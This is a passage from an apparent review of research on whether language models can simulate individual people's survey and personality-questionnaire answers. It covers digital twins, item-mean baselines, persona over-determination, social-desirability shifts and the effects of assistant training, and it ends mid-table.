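If neuroticism correlates 0.30 with real stress scores, and the regression's predicted scores correlate 0.60 with the real ones (*R* = 0.60), then neuroticism correlates 0.50 with the predicted scores. The regression leaves out noise and also real differences between people with the same Big Five answers, such as having a sick parent or a bad boss. A language model given only those answers leaves out the same things.

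Hsu and colleagues provide evidence that noise is not the full explanation. They used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven scales. For each scale, they gave a student's answers to 14 versions of small open models as a persona and had the models predict the student's answers to the other six. The smallest models' correlations were too weak, with a slope of 0.52 for one model with half a billion parameters. But for the models with at least 7 billion parameters, the slopes were still between 1.19 and 1.39 after correction for human measurement error. Perhaps the result depends on the scales, since most of those in Liu and colleagues' data concern distress and coping, which neuroticism covers fairly well, whereas the students also answered questions about empathy and their sense of self.

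Liu and colleagues also found that models with steeper slopes predicted individuals better, and they infer that exaggeration helps the models predict. But random variation in a model's answers would both lower its slope and worsen its predictions, so the better models may just have been less noisy.

Predicted correlations that match the real ones in pattern but not in size can still help a researcher choose which of nine scales to include in a study of neuroticism, or see whether a new scale will overlap with an old one. They are unsuitable for planning the size of the study, because a researcher who expects a correlation of 0.43 instead of 0.30 would recruit about 40 people instead of 85 (for 80% power). Dividing the predicted correlations by the slope would help only if the slope were known in advance, and it ranged from 1.38 to 1.62 between models on the same data.

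The company also can't use the simulated stress scores to find out what the new scale adds. The scores can't show, for example, whether stress predicts sick leave over and above personality, because the model derived them from the personality answers.

### Fifteen questionnaires

Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, tested a wider range of questionnaires. The 15 they used cover subjects from empathy to green values, and the answers come from the 2,058 people in the Twin-2K-500 panel.

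For each of 139 ordered pairs of questionnaires, three open models received 40 people's verbatim answers to one questionnaire and predicted their answers to the other. Across the pairs, the simulated correlations between the two questionnaires tracked the human ones at *r* = 0.70 to 0.73. The simulated correlations had the right direction for 83% to 87% of pairs, and their average error was 0.19 to 0.32.

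An *r* of 0.70 is an R² of about 0.5, far below the 0.88 in the Chinese data, but part of the difference comes from the small samples. Even the real correlations among 40 people agreed with those of the full panel at only 0.81, so 0.81 is a fairer standard than 1.

The errors in size are a bigger problem. Lee and Wang report no baseline without a language model, but we can estimate a rough one from their figures. In the largest group, 75 pairs of only distantly related questionnaires, the human correlations had a standard deviation of 0.146. Guessing the average human correlation for every pair would therefore give an average error of at most 0.146. The models' errors were between 0.19 and 0.30.

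The results also depended on which questionnaire the model received and which it filled in. In people, the correlation between empathy and conscientiousness is the same in both directions. When Qwen 3.8 received the empathy answers and filled in the conscientiousness scale, the correlation was +0.63, and in the other direction it was −0.41. The largest disagreements between directions tended to involve questionnaires that are nearly unrelated in people. Running both directions is an easy way to find these disagreements, provided that people have filled in both questionnaires.

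In a test on six pairs, raising the temperature increased the error for all three models, even though the added noise might be expected to weaken exaggerated correlations.

Simulated scores correlated only 0.15 to 0.21 on average with the same person's real scores. But individuals in this panel are hard to predict. Even a regression that Ahn and colleagues trained on other participants' answers explained only 15% of the variance in people's deviations on single items.

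### Unseen questions in a Taiwanese election survey

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, split a 2024 Taiwanese election survey into 28 questions, which they gave the model along with a person's answers, and 14 questions whose answers the model had to predict. The prompt also included five demographic facts and the population's answer distributions. They counted how often the model picked exactly the answer the person had given.

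| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5 27B) | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on about 960 respondents | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without any training on individual respondents. Giving everyone the most common answer reaches 80%. The forest beat that baseline by 11.7 points and the language model by 5.5, slightly less than half as much. The language model's prompt also included some human data, since its answer distributions came from people who had answered the questions.

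Accuracy differed greatly between topics. The three language models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, about the same as the forest, presumably because party loyalty largely determines the answer. They averaged 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, compared with 56% for the forest. Two of the three models gave answers to this question that varied more from person to person than the real answers did, possibly because they inferred too much from party loyalty. Ku and colleagues consider whether safety training made the models evasive on a sensitive subject, but removing it improved one model's accuracy on the question and worsened another's.

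### Related questions, and people who have answered both

The known answers need to be related to the ones being predicted. In Lee and Wang's data, the agreement between simulated and human correlations fell from about 0.8 for moderately related questionnaires to about 0.6 for distant ones. Adding more questionnaires to the prompt was no substitute for a relevant one. Llama 3.1 made better predictions from a person's answers to all 14 other questionnaires than from a typical single questionnaire, but for 10 of 13 scales its predictions from the best single questionnaire were better still. In the Taiwanese survey, every question to be predicted had at least one related question among the 28 in the prompt.

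A language model that knows too few of a person's answers may predict the others no better than a method that only compares the meaning of texts. *LLMs as survey respondents* compared three models with a baseline that picks the answer closest in meaning to something the person has already said. In a survey about light electric vehicles, the models had no clear advantage when they knew only about four of a person's 21 answers. They did better in a survey about self-driving cars, but its data are public and may have been in their training data.

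Checking whether the simulation worked also requires people who have answered both questionnaires. Forty are too few, because a correlation from 40 people has a standard error of about 0.16, as large as many of the correlations in question. With 400 people the standard error is about 0.05, but that is also enough data to train an ordinary statistical model, which may well predict better than the language model. Ma and Powell trained random forests on their 376 respondents, and these got 49.6% of answers right from eight similar attitudes, while GPT-4o got 45.2%.

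## Comparing each simulated person with the real person

A company can use a simulation to find out which employees are stressed only if each simulated employee answers as the real one would. A researcher who has the real answers can check this person by person, but the two most common scores for this can be high even if the simulation contains no information about any individual.

### The same answer for everyone

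Here are invented answers from Joan, the auctioneer and the dentist to three IPIP items, with two sets of predictions. Simulation A predicts each item's mean for all three people. Simulation B predicts every difference between the people correctly but is one point off on each answer.

| Item | Real answers (Joan, auctioneer, dentist) | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathize with others' feelings | 5, 4, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |
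| Insult people | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Am the life of the party | 2, 4, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 5, 4 |

Researchers often calculate accuracy in such studies by dividing the average error by the range of the scale, which is 4 here, and subtracting the result from 1. Simulation A's average error of 0.67 points gives an accuracy of 83%, and Simulation B's average error of 1 point gives an accuracy of 75%.

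The other common score is the correlation across items between a person's real and simulated answers, averaged over people. Simulation A scores 0.90 and simulation B scores 0.32. All three people agree more with the item about sympathy than with the one about insults, so a prediction that follows the item means does well for each of them.

A better test takes one item at a time. The researcher subtracts the item mean from the real and simulated answers, then correlates the resulting deviations across people. On the sympathy item, the real deviations are +1, 0 and −1. Simulation A predicts a deviation of 0 for everyone, so the correlation can't be calculated, while simulation B has a correlation of 1 on all three items.

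Subtracting the item mean doesn't change the correlation for a single item, but it is essential when pooling many items. Otherwise, differences between items would count as success at telling people apart. The score that Ahn and colleagues used in their shuffling test, the squared correlation of the pooled deviations, is the share of the variance in people's deviations that the predictions account for. Because it subtracts the human item mean from both sets of answers, the score also falls when a simulation's answers are too high on some items and too low on others. Simulation B would score 0.43 this way, but 1 if its own item means were subtracted from its answers instead. The choice matters less in Ahn and colleagues' data, where using the model's own item means would raise GPT-4.1's score from 4.4% to 5.7%.

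### Two-hour interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known favourable result. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their childhood, work, money, politics and other topics, following a script that sociologists had written for a different project. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

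GPT-4o then received each person's full transcript and picked the same GSS answer as that person 69% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Dividing 69% by 81% gives the widely quoted 85%.

Such a ratio is hard to judge without knowing how well a prediction made with no information about the person would score. A 2026 revision of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports this baseline for 132 of the questions.

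| Prediction | Same answer as the participant | Relative to the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 57.2% | 73% |
| Simulation from demographics | 58.6% | 74% |
| Simulation from the interview | 68.2% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 71.8% | 91% |
| Participant, two weeks later | 78.8% | 100% |

A prediction that treats everyone alike is already 73% as accurate as the participants' own retest answers. The interview simulation, at 87%, closes about half the gap between that baseline and the retest. Adding each person's other survey answers raises the figure to 91% and closes about two thirds of the gap. These fractions are much lower than 87% and 91%, but far higher than the demographic simulation's.

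For the Big Five, Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 with GPT-4o and 0.83 with Opus 5.5, compared with 0.95 when the participants retook the test. These correlations are calculated across one person's five trait scores, as was the correlation on which simulation A did well. The demographic simulation reaches 0.73, even though its average error of 0.65 points is no smaller than the error from predicting the sample mean for everyone.

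The revision also reports correlations across people for each trait, which average 0.56 for the interview simulation and 0.86 for the retest. A correlation of 0.56 is still useful, and slightly higher than the 0.43 to 0.52 that other researchers got using half-hour interviews and older models. With GPT-4o, the correlation ranged from 0.35 for agreeableness to 0.68 for neuroticism.

Single personality items are much harder to simulate. The interview simulation chose the same option as the participant 40% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 57% of the time when retested. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for the simulation and 0.41 for the retest. The simulation's kappa was higher for political attitudes (0.28) and for facts and behaviour (0.46).

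In the games, the two kinds of correlation rank the simulations differently. Across one person's five choices, the demographic simulation correlated 0.56 with the real choices and the interview simulation 0.48. Across people within each game, the interview simulation correlated 0.11 and the demographic simulation 0.04, compared with 0.44 for the retest. The first kind of correlation mostly measures how well a simulation predicts which games attract larger amounts.

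### The same people in new studies

Much of the other evidence comes from the panel of 2,058 Americans that Lee and Wang also used. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released the panel's answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 about personality. Researchers often call a simulation built from one person's answers a digital twin. The first twins built from these data had an average accuracy of 72%, which was 88% of the participants' retest accuracy, and Toubia and colleagues considered them promising for predicting individuals.

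For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions with varying amounts of information about each person.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
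|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation without any information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

Adding the 500 answers to the demographics changed accuracy by only 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The correlation improved more clearly, but it is still low at 0.197, or about 4% when squared. The correlations were at least mostly in the same direction, with 157 of the 164 above zero.

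In Peng and colleagues' study, the full record raised the correlation for one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. They explain this with an example of two people who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. If the demographic twins both answer 3 and the full twins answer 3 and 5, the average error is 1 point in both cases, but only the full twins show who feels less in control.

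Changing the set-up didn't help much. A temperature of zero gave the best correlation, 0.232, and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Replacing the full record with a summary about a tenth as long made little difference. Correlations were higher for outcomes related to personality, which is mildly encouraging for anyone simulating personality questionnaires, and lower for political outcomes and those with an obviously respectable answer.

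*Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?* (Stojanov, 2026) comes closer to that use. Stojanov had 177 people complete a questionnaire on 91 psychological constructs and had GPT-4o answer it as each of them, once from demographics alone and once with their Big Five scores added. Adding the scores brought the variation in the simulated answers much closer to that in the human answers, but improved the correlations across people only modestly. Ahn and colleagues quote average correlations from the study of 0.08 to 0.29, depending on the persona. These are lower than the 0.37 to 0.44 in Liu and colleagues' Chinese data, perhaps because the 91 constructs are likely to include many that are only weakly related to the Big Five.

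The lowest figure is a median correlation of 0.028, which Ahn and colleagues quote from *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). That paper warns against treating its correlations as the best that any digital twin could achieve. It also notes that a correlation may be low because the model is poor or because the human answers are hard for anyone to predict.

### How much of a deviation is predictable

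Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to separate these causes, because the participants answered 88 of the questions a second time. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of them to split each deviation from the item mean into three parts:

deviation = general tendency + question-specific part + noise

A person's general tendency is how much higher or lower they answer than other people across all the questions. The question-specific part is whatever else recurs when they answer the same question again. For example, Joan might generally choose slightly lower numbers than most people but reliably choose a high one for "Worry about things". These two parts together are the stable signal, and noise is the part of the answer that changes when the person repeats the question.

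Nobody can split a single answer this way. But if the noise on two occasions is unrelated, only the stable signal can make people's deviations correlate from one occasion to the next, so

correlation between occasions = variance of the stable signal / variance of the deviations.

Given the correlation of 0.61 reported earlier (0.612 to three decimals), stable signal makes up 61.2% of the variance. Of those 61.2 percentage points, the general tendency accounts for only 6.4 and the question-specific part for 54.8.

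A perfect prediction of everyone's stable signal would explain 61.2% of the variance in deviations. A person's own earlier answer would explain only 0.612², or about 37%, because that answer also contains noise. GPT-4.1 mini, role-playing each participant based on their other answers, explained 5.3%. Some of the variance it missed was noise, but most was stable signal.

Noise also affects comparisons between groups of people. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and they describe this as a bias. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, the interview simulation's accuracy differed by 4.0 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. But the groups also differed by 3.5 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers, and the people with the least education were both the hardest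 to predict and the least consistent. Some of the apparent bias may therefore reflect noisier answers.

### Four datasets and the item mean

Ahn and colleagues scored existing simulations on four datasets. For each one, they also calculated how accurately the item mean, estimated from other people's answers, predicted each person's answers. The last column gives the share of the variance in deviations that the model matched.

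| Data | Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the item mean | Deviations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 American election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four. It also did better on the second common score. In the 19 new studies, the item means had a correlation of 0.415 with a typical participant's answers across questions, compared with 0.350 for GPT-4.1's predictions. Ahn and colleagues call such models item-mean surrogates, because most of their accuracy comes from predicting what people answer on average.

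Like the comparison with a copula, this one is not quite fair, because the item mean requires other people's answers to the same question and the model gets none. But it does show that an accuracy of about 75% is no evidence that a simulation can tell people apart. The two highest scores for matching deviations also deserve some caution, because the election survey contributed only four items and the Twin-2K-500 score is an average of results that vary widely between questions.

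To see those differences, Ahn and colleagues looked at the question-specific part alone. GPT-4.1 mini recovered about a tenth of it, while people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. (Noise keeps the earlier answers from recovering all of it. The variances above give an expected share of 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or about 59%.) The model recovered a larger share of the general tendency, about a third, but there was much less of that to recover.

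The question-specific signal that the model recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other topics. People's answers were about equally stable in the two sets, with question-specific signal making up 55.7% of the variance in the first and 49.7% in the second. The overall figure of a tenth therefore averages moderate success on policy questions with almost complete failure on the rest. The personas in these data included the participants' personality answers, so the figure doesn't apply directly to simulating a personality questionnaire.

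It is harder to say whether the personas lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. In the 19 new studies, the models matched 0.1% of the deviation variance with no information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. A regression on the same records matched 9.0% in those studies and about 15% in Twin-2K-500. The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much relevant information as the models used. But the regression was trained on other participants' answers to each question, so it could learn how the records relate to that question, while the models had to infer this without those answers.

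### Why the favourable and unfavourable results can both be true

The disagreement about the digital twins comes from the choice of score. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original evaluation of Twin-2K-500, the model reached 89.0% of the participants' retest accuracy, while predicting the item mean reached 92.6%. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people, which predicting the item mean cannot raise, and got a much less favourable result from twins of the same participants. They also note that the high correlations in the interview study are not comparable with theirs, for the reason that simulation A illustrates.

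The choice of score can't fully explain the results, though. The interview simulations beat the most common answer by 11 percentage points, and their Big Five scores correlated 0.56 with the real people's scores, even when the correlation was calculated across people. Ahn and colleagues did not analyse the interview data, so their conclusion about item-mean surrogates may not apply to these simulations.

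Researchers can also compare each simulated answer with the answer the model gives when the prompt contains nothing about the person. The twins in the 19 new studies were closer to this generic answer (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real person's answer (0.252). By contrast, Opus 5.5's simulations agreed with the real person more often (73% of the time) than with the generic answer (64%) when the prompt included both interviews and survey answers. With demographics alone, they agreed more often with the generic answer (75%) than with the real person (61%).

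A likely reason is that the interviews covered many of the topics in the GSS. Even after Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, participants had in their interviews stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and given a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviewer didn't ask about personality traits, and the match on single personality items was accordingly poor. The contrast between policy questions and other questions in Twin-2K-500 also fits this explanation.

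The choice of model also affects accuracy, but less than the information the model gets about the person. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 raised GSS accuracy by about 4 points on average, while replacing demographics with an interview raised it by about 9 with either model. Most of that gain remained when Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, which lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

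### Training the model on people's answers

If a model uses a persona poorly, a researcher can try fine-tuning it, which means training it further on real people's answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, then tested it on the new studies. Ahn and colleagues compared the results with those of the untuned model.

| | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
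| Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Average error in item means (0–100 scale) | 8.6 | 20.3 |
| Question-specific signal recovered (% of variance in deviations) | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Fine-tuning made the answers vary almost as much as human answers, but the extra variation mostly didn't match the real differences between people. A researcher who checked only the spread would have chosen the fine-tuned model, which was worse. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on 500 personas lowered the share of signal recovered from 5.7% to 0.5%.

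In the SocSci210 data, gains from fine-tuning did not carry over to new experiments, which may be one reason for such failures. After ordinary fine-tuning on 170 experiments, the model matched 7.6% of the variance in deviations in those experiments but only 0.7% in the other 40. An untuned GPT-4o mini scored 1.5% and 1.8%. A different training method gave a more even result (3.7% and 1.8%) but did no better than the untuned model on the new experiments.

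Park and colleagues had more success because their model didn't have to answer new questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on interviews and survey answers from some participants, then tested it on other participants with the same questions. Fine-tuning raised GSS accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, above the 72.8% that Opus 5.5 reached with the same information. A version trained with only demographics reached 62.2%, so information about the individual beyond demographics was still necessary. Much of the benefit of such training doesn't require a language model, since ordinary decision trees trained on other participants' answers reached 72.6%.

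It is less clear why fine-tuning did so much harm in Twin-2K-500. The training was light, and 500 personas may have been too few. If a fine-tuned model will have to answer new questions, researchers should test it on whole questionnaires left out of its training, as well as on new people.

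## Why simulated answers depart from human ones

Researchers have three main explanations for the poor match between simulated and real people. The model may rely too heavily on the persona, it may prefer answers that sound good, or the training that turned it into a helpful assistant may have removed variety from its answers. The explanations overlap, and the evidence is much better at describing the departures than at establishing what causes them. (Memorised questionnaires are probably a minor factor at most, given how few items the models in the Lithuanian recall test could reproduce.)

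### Personas that settle too much

*Answering the persona, not the person*, the European study that includes the repeat experiment, provides the most detailed evidence. In the main study, Suchecki and Florès used 14,000 personas, 500 from each of the 28 countries, and compared the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini with those of the real person behind each persona.

To measure the persona's influence, they fitted a regression that predicts answers from the 31 facts in the persona, once for the people and once for each model. They then put the results on a common scale:

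persona-driven variance = *R*² × variance of the answers / variance of people's answers

On life satisfaction, for example, GPT-5-mini's answers had 0.463 times the variance of people's answers, and the persona predicted 88.7% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers. The variance predicted by the persona was therefore 0.411 times the total variance of people's answers, compared with 0.826 times for Gemini and 0.224 times for people. The table shows averages over all 15 questions.

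| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of answers | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Persona-driven variance | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective number of dimensions (maximum 15) | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the persona determines the simulated answer far more than the same facts determine a real person's answer. Differences between personas produce 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the simulated answers as the same differences do among people. This ratio is more telling than the share of variance in the models' answers that the persona explains. A high share would be unsurprising, because when a model is given only a persona, nothing else except chance can make its answers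 vary.

The typical answer in the table is what the regression fitted to people predicts for someone with that profile. The models' answers are closer to it than real people's are. Even after the researchers removed each model's average shift on every question, the mean squared distance from the typical answer was 0.43 for GPT-5-mini and 0.59 for Gemini, compared with 0.81 for people. This suggests that the models answer like a judge applying a rule to a few clues about a person. But being closer than people is a low standard, because everything individual about a person moves their answers away from the typical one. Giving everyone the mean answer to each question would reduce the distance to about 0.2.

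Also, only around half of the persona-driven variance in the models' answers reflects differences that the persona predicts among people. The amount that does, calculated by multiplying the variance of a model's answers by their squared correlation with the typical answer, averages about 0.20 across the questions for GPT-5-mini and 0.32 for Gemini.

### Which facts the models use

To find out which facts matter, Suchecki and Florès added them to the regression one at a time, in many random orders, and averaged how much each fact improved the prediction. Among people, life satisfaction depended most on how they felt about their income (29% of the predictable variance), their health (22%) and their country (16%). GPT-5-mini's answers also depended most on income (36%) and health (31%), but the third most important fact was the person's main activity, such as paid work or retirement. For Gemini's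 answers, income alone accounted for 56%.

On other questions, the models relied heavily on whichever fact sounded most like the question. On how important it is for children to learn obedience, the person's own attitude to following rules accounted for 67% of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 10% in people's. In units of human variance, this fact contributed 0.82 to the model's answers and 0.02 to people's. Across all questions, the 21 personal values accounted for 70% of the predictable variance for GPT-5-mini, 53% for Gemini and 37% for people. Country accounted for 32% for people, but only 9% for GPT-5-mini and 14% for Gemini.

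The prompt may have contributed to this. It was always in English, mentioned the country in a single line at the start, and listed the personal values just before the question. The researchers did not vary this order.

They tested whether GPT-5-mini used the facts that the regression picked out. For 1,000 personas, they hid the three most important facts for each question, either by deleting the lines or by replacing the entries with "not recorded". For life satisfaction, these facts were income, health and main activity. The persona-driven variance fell to 10% of its original level with the lines deleted and to 12% with the entries replaced, and the share of personas giving the most common answer rose by more than 26 percentage points. The personas still included age, education, household size and all the values, but GPT-5-mini now gave most of them nearly the same answer.

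Over the 15 questions, hiding three facts removed about half of the persona-driven variance. The two methods gave similar results, so a shorter prompt can't be the main reason for the drop. The variance explained by the remaining 28 facts rose somewhat, from 0.18 to 0.23, which made up for 14% to 19% of what the hidden facts had contributed. On the question of whether to admit immigrants from other ethnic groups, the persona-driven variance rose by about a fifth, as GPT-5-mini relied instead on the person's liking for new experiences.

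Suchecki and Florès find it worrying that the model's answers varied less when it had less information, with no sign of uncertainty. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Guessing the average is sensible for predicting one unknown person's answers, but a simulated group should vary as much as the real one, even when the researcher doesn't know people's income and health.

### Could noisy human answers explain the gap?

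People answer inconsistently, but this noise is not a plausible explanation for why the persona predicts their answers poorly. Suchecki and Florès calculated that if 70% of the variance in human answers were reliable, the persona would explain 27% of that reliable part. The corresponding figure for GPT-5-mini, corrected for its own run-to-run noise, is 88%. For a typical question, the gap would close only if the reliability of human answers were as low as 0.22. Retest correlations for single items are usually around 0.6.

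Noise in the persona is harder to rule out. The value ratings are also single answers that people might not repeat, but the model treats them as exact. Suppose a rating has a reliability of 0.61 and the model applies the relation that holds between people's true values and their attitudes. The variance it derives from that rating would then be 1 / 0.61² = 2.7 times too large, about the size of the overall gap. This is a rough calculation for a single fact. Noise in the persona also can't explain why the models followed the typical answer so loosely, or why they gave so little weight to country, which people report without error.

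Noise also matters for the number of dimensions, which measures how independently the answers to different questions vary. For 15 questions it equals

15 / (1 + 14 × mean squared correlation between questions).

The number of dimensions is 15 if the questions are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. The 9.7 dimensions for people correspond to a typical correlation of 0.20, and the models' 5.0 and 5.3 dimensions correspond to 0.38 and 0.36. With a reliability of 0.61, the typical correlation for people would be 0.32 without the noise, and their answers would span only about six dimensions. GPT-5-mini's answers would span about four after the same correction. So the simulated answers are still too closely connected, but the published comparison makes the difference look larger than it probably is.

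Models could produce much of this pattern by always choosing the most likely answer. Suppose 60% of people who like to follow rules agree that children should learn obedience, and 40% of other people do. A model that gives each group's most common answer turns a difference of 20 percentage points into one of 100, and removes all disagreement within the groups. If the most common answer is the same in both groups, the difference disappears instead. Both effects appeared in the European data, where the models' answers about obedience had about 1.5 times the variance of people's answers, and their answers about interest in politics had less than a quarter of it.

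But this tendency doesn't explain which answer the models give. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" in politics for nearly everyone, but 55% of the real respondents were hardly or not at all interested, so the model was wrong about the most likely answer.

### Answers that sound good

A general preference for respectable answers, such as being interested in politics, could explain some of the differences between simulated and human answers, but it would have to be quite selective to explain them all. Gemini and GPT-5-mini shifted in the same direction on 12 of the 15 European questions, often towards answers that many people would consider admirable. Their personas worried more about climate change than the real respondents, felt more responsible for it, and were more likely to see other people as helpful and fair. However, Gemini's personas were less trusting than the real respondents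 and had a lower opinion of the effects of immigration, while GPT-5-mini's were more trusting and had a higher opinion.

Personality questionnaires are a natural test for such a preference, since few people want to seem lazy or neurotic. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at a time instead of one, its average score rose from 3.31 to 4.09 for openness and fell from 2.87 to 2.02 for neuroticism. Across the five traits, scores shifted by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, always in the more flattering direction.

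Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift towards flattering scores to the models recognising the test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell more than 90% of the time that the items came from a personality questionnaire. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its scores even when it saw only one item, which can't be explained by a model keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones. When every item was reversed, the scores still shifted in the flattering direction, by about half as much. A tendency to agree with everything would have made them less flattering, so it can't be the full explanation.

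These models answered without a persona, and they are now old. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models with factorial surveys, in which respondents judge invented cases whose details vary at random. People can't easily tell which detail the researcher is studying, so they have less opportunity to give the respectable answer. In one of the four surveys, respondents imagined being a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men who were not trans. Four of the six models with assistant training rated trans women 0.05 to 0.15 points higher than those men, and the other two rated both groups almost equally.

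The same models still tended to favour stereotypes in another test, which asks questions about two people without giving enough information to answer them. Weeber and colleagues therefore suspect that words like "trans" trigger polite behaviour that the models learned in training, but they did not test this. One of their results counts against it, because the version of Mistral without assistant training favoured trans women by 0.17 points, slightly more than the version with it, which favoured them by 0.15.

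A persona does not necessarily prevent such answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey and asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), GPT-4o's answers did not vary, and a model that Ziaei had trained on other questions from the survey answered 1 for all 1,544 people. The real average in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o's answers did vary when it first estimated how the answers would be distributed and then drew from that distribution, so the model contained some information about disagreement among people. However, this method reduced its accuracy by 12 percentage points.

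Models also differ in how they describe themselves, which affects their scores on many questionnaires. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), 50 models answered 45 questionnaires without a persona, one item per call. A single dimension accounted for 47% of the differences between the models' scores. Models at one end agreed more with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and those at the other with statements that sound socially desirable. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human, their answers to many items about inner experience differed less from one another. Role-play may therefore make some models more likely to claim feelings, but the study did not compare the results with real people's answers.

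Real people also flatter themselves on questionnaires, so a perfect simulation would reproduce that bias to the same degree. The problem is that the simulated answers are more flattering than human ones.

### What training does to variety

Many researchers suspect that the training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant makes simulated answers too agreeable and too alike. The most direct way to check is to compare a model's answers before and after this training.

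*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and trained versions of six small models, which answered a Big Five questionnaire as themselves. The trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their scores also varied less between repeats for every trait except agreeableness.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to simulating a population. It compared three base models with their trained versions on 59 questions about the American economy. The models either answered in their own words as members of groups such as Republicans or Protestants, or estimated the distribution of answers directly. The table shows the average distance from the human distribution (lower is better). Choosing every option equally often would score 0.58.

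| Model | Version | Answering as individuals | Estimating the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| | Trained | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| | Trained | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Base | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| | Trained | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The trained models have learned something about how opinions vary, but this doesn't show when they answer as individuals. They also made differences between groups about twice as large as they are among people, whereas the base models made them about 30% too small. This exaggeration resembles over-determination and fits the tendency to choose the most likely answer. Suchecki and Florès did not test any base models, so nobody knows whether their personas would have influenced a base model more realistically.

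Personality questionnaires contain some questions that divide people and others that people largely agree about. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, found that base models were more accurate on the first kind and trained models were more accurate on the second.

To see which part of the training reduces the variety of answers, Ziaei followed one model from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B through the three stages that produced Tulu 3. The model first learned to imitate example answers to instructions, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally received rewards for answers that a program could check. Before the first stage and after each one, it simulated respondents from 12 countries answering six questions. The table compares the standard deviation of the model's answers with that of people's answers.

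| Stage | Five Western countries | Seven other countries | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| After example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
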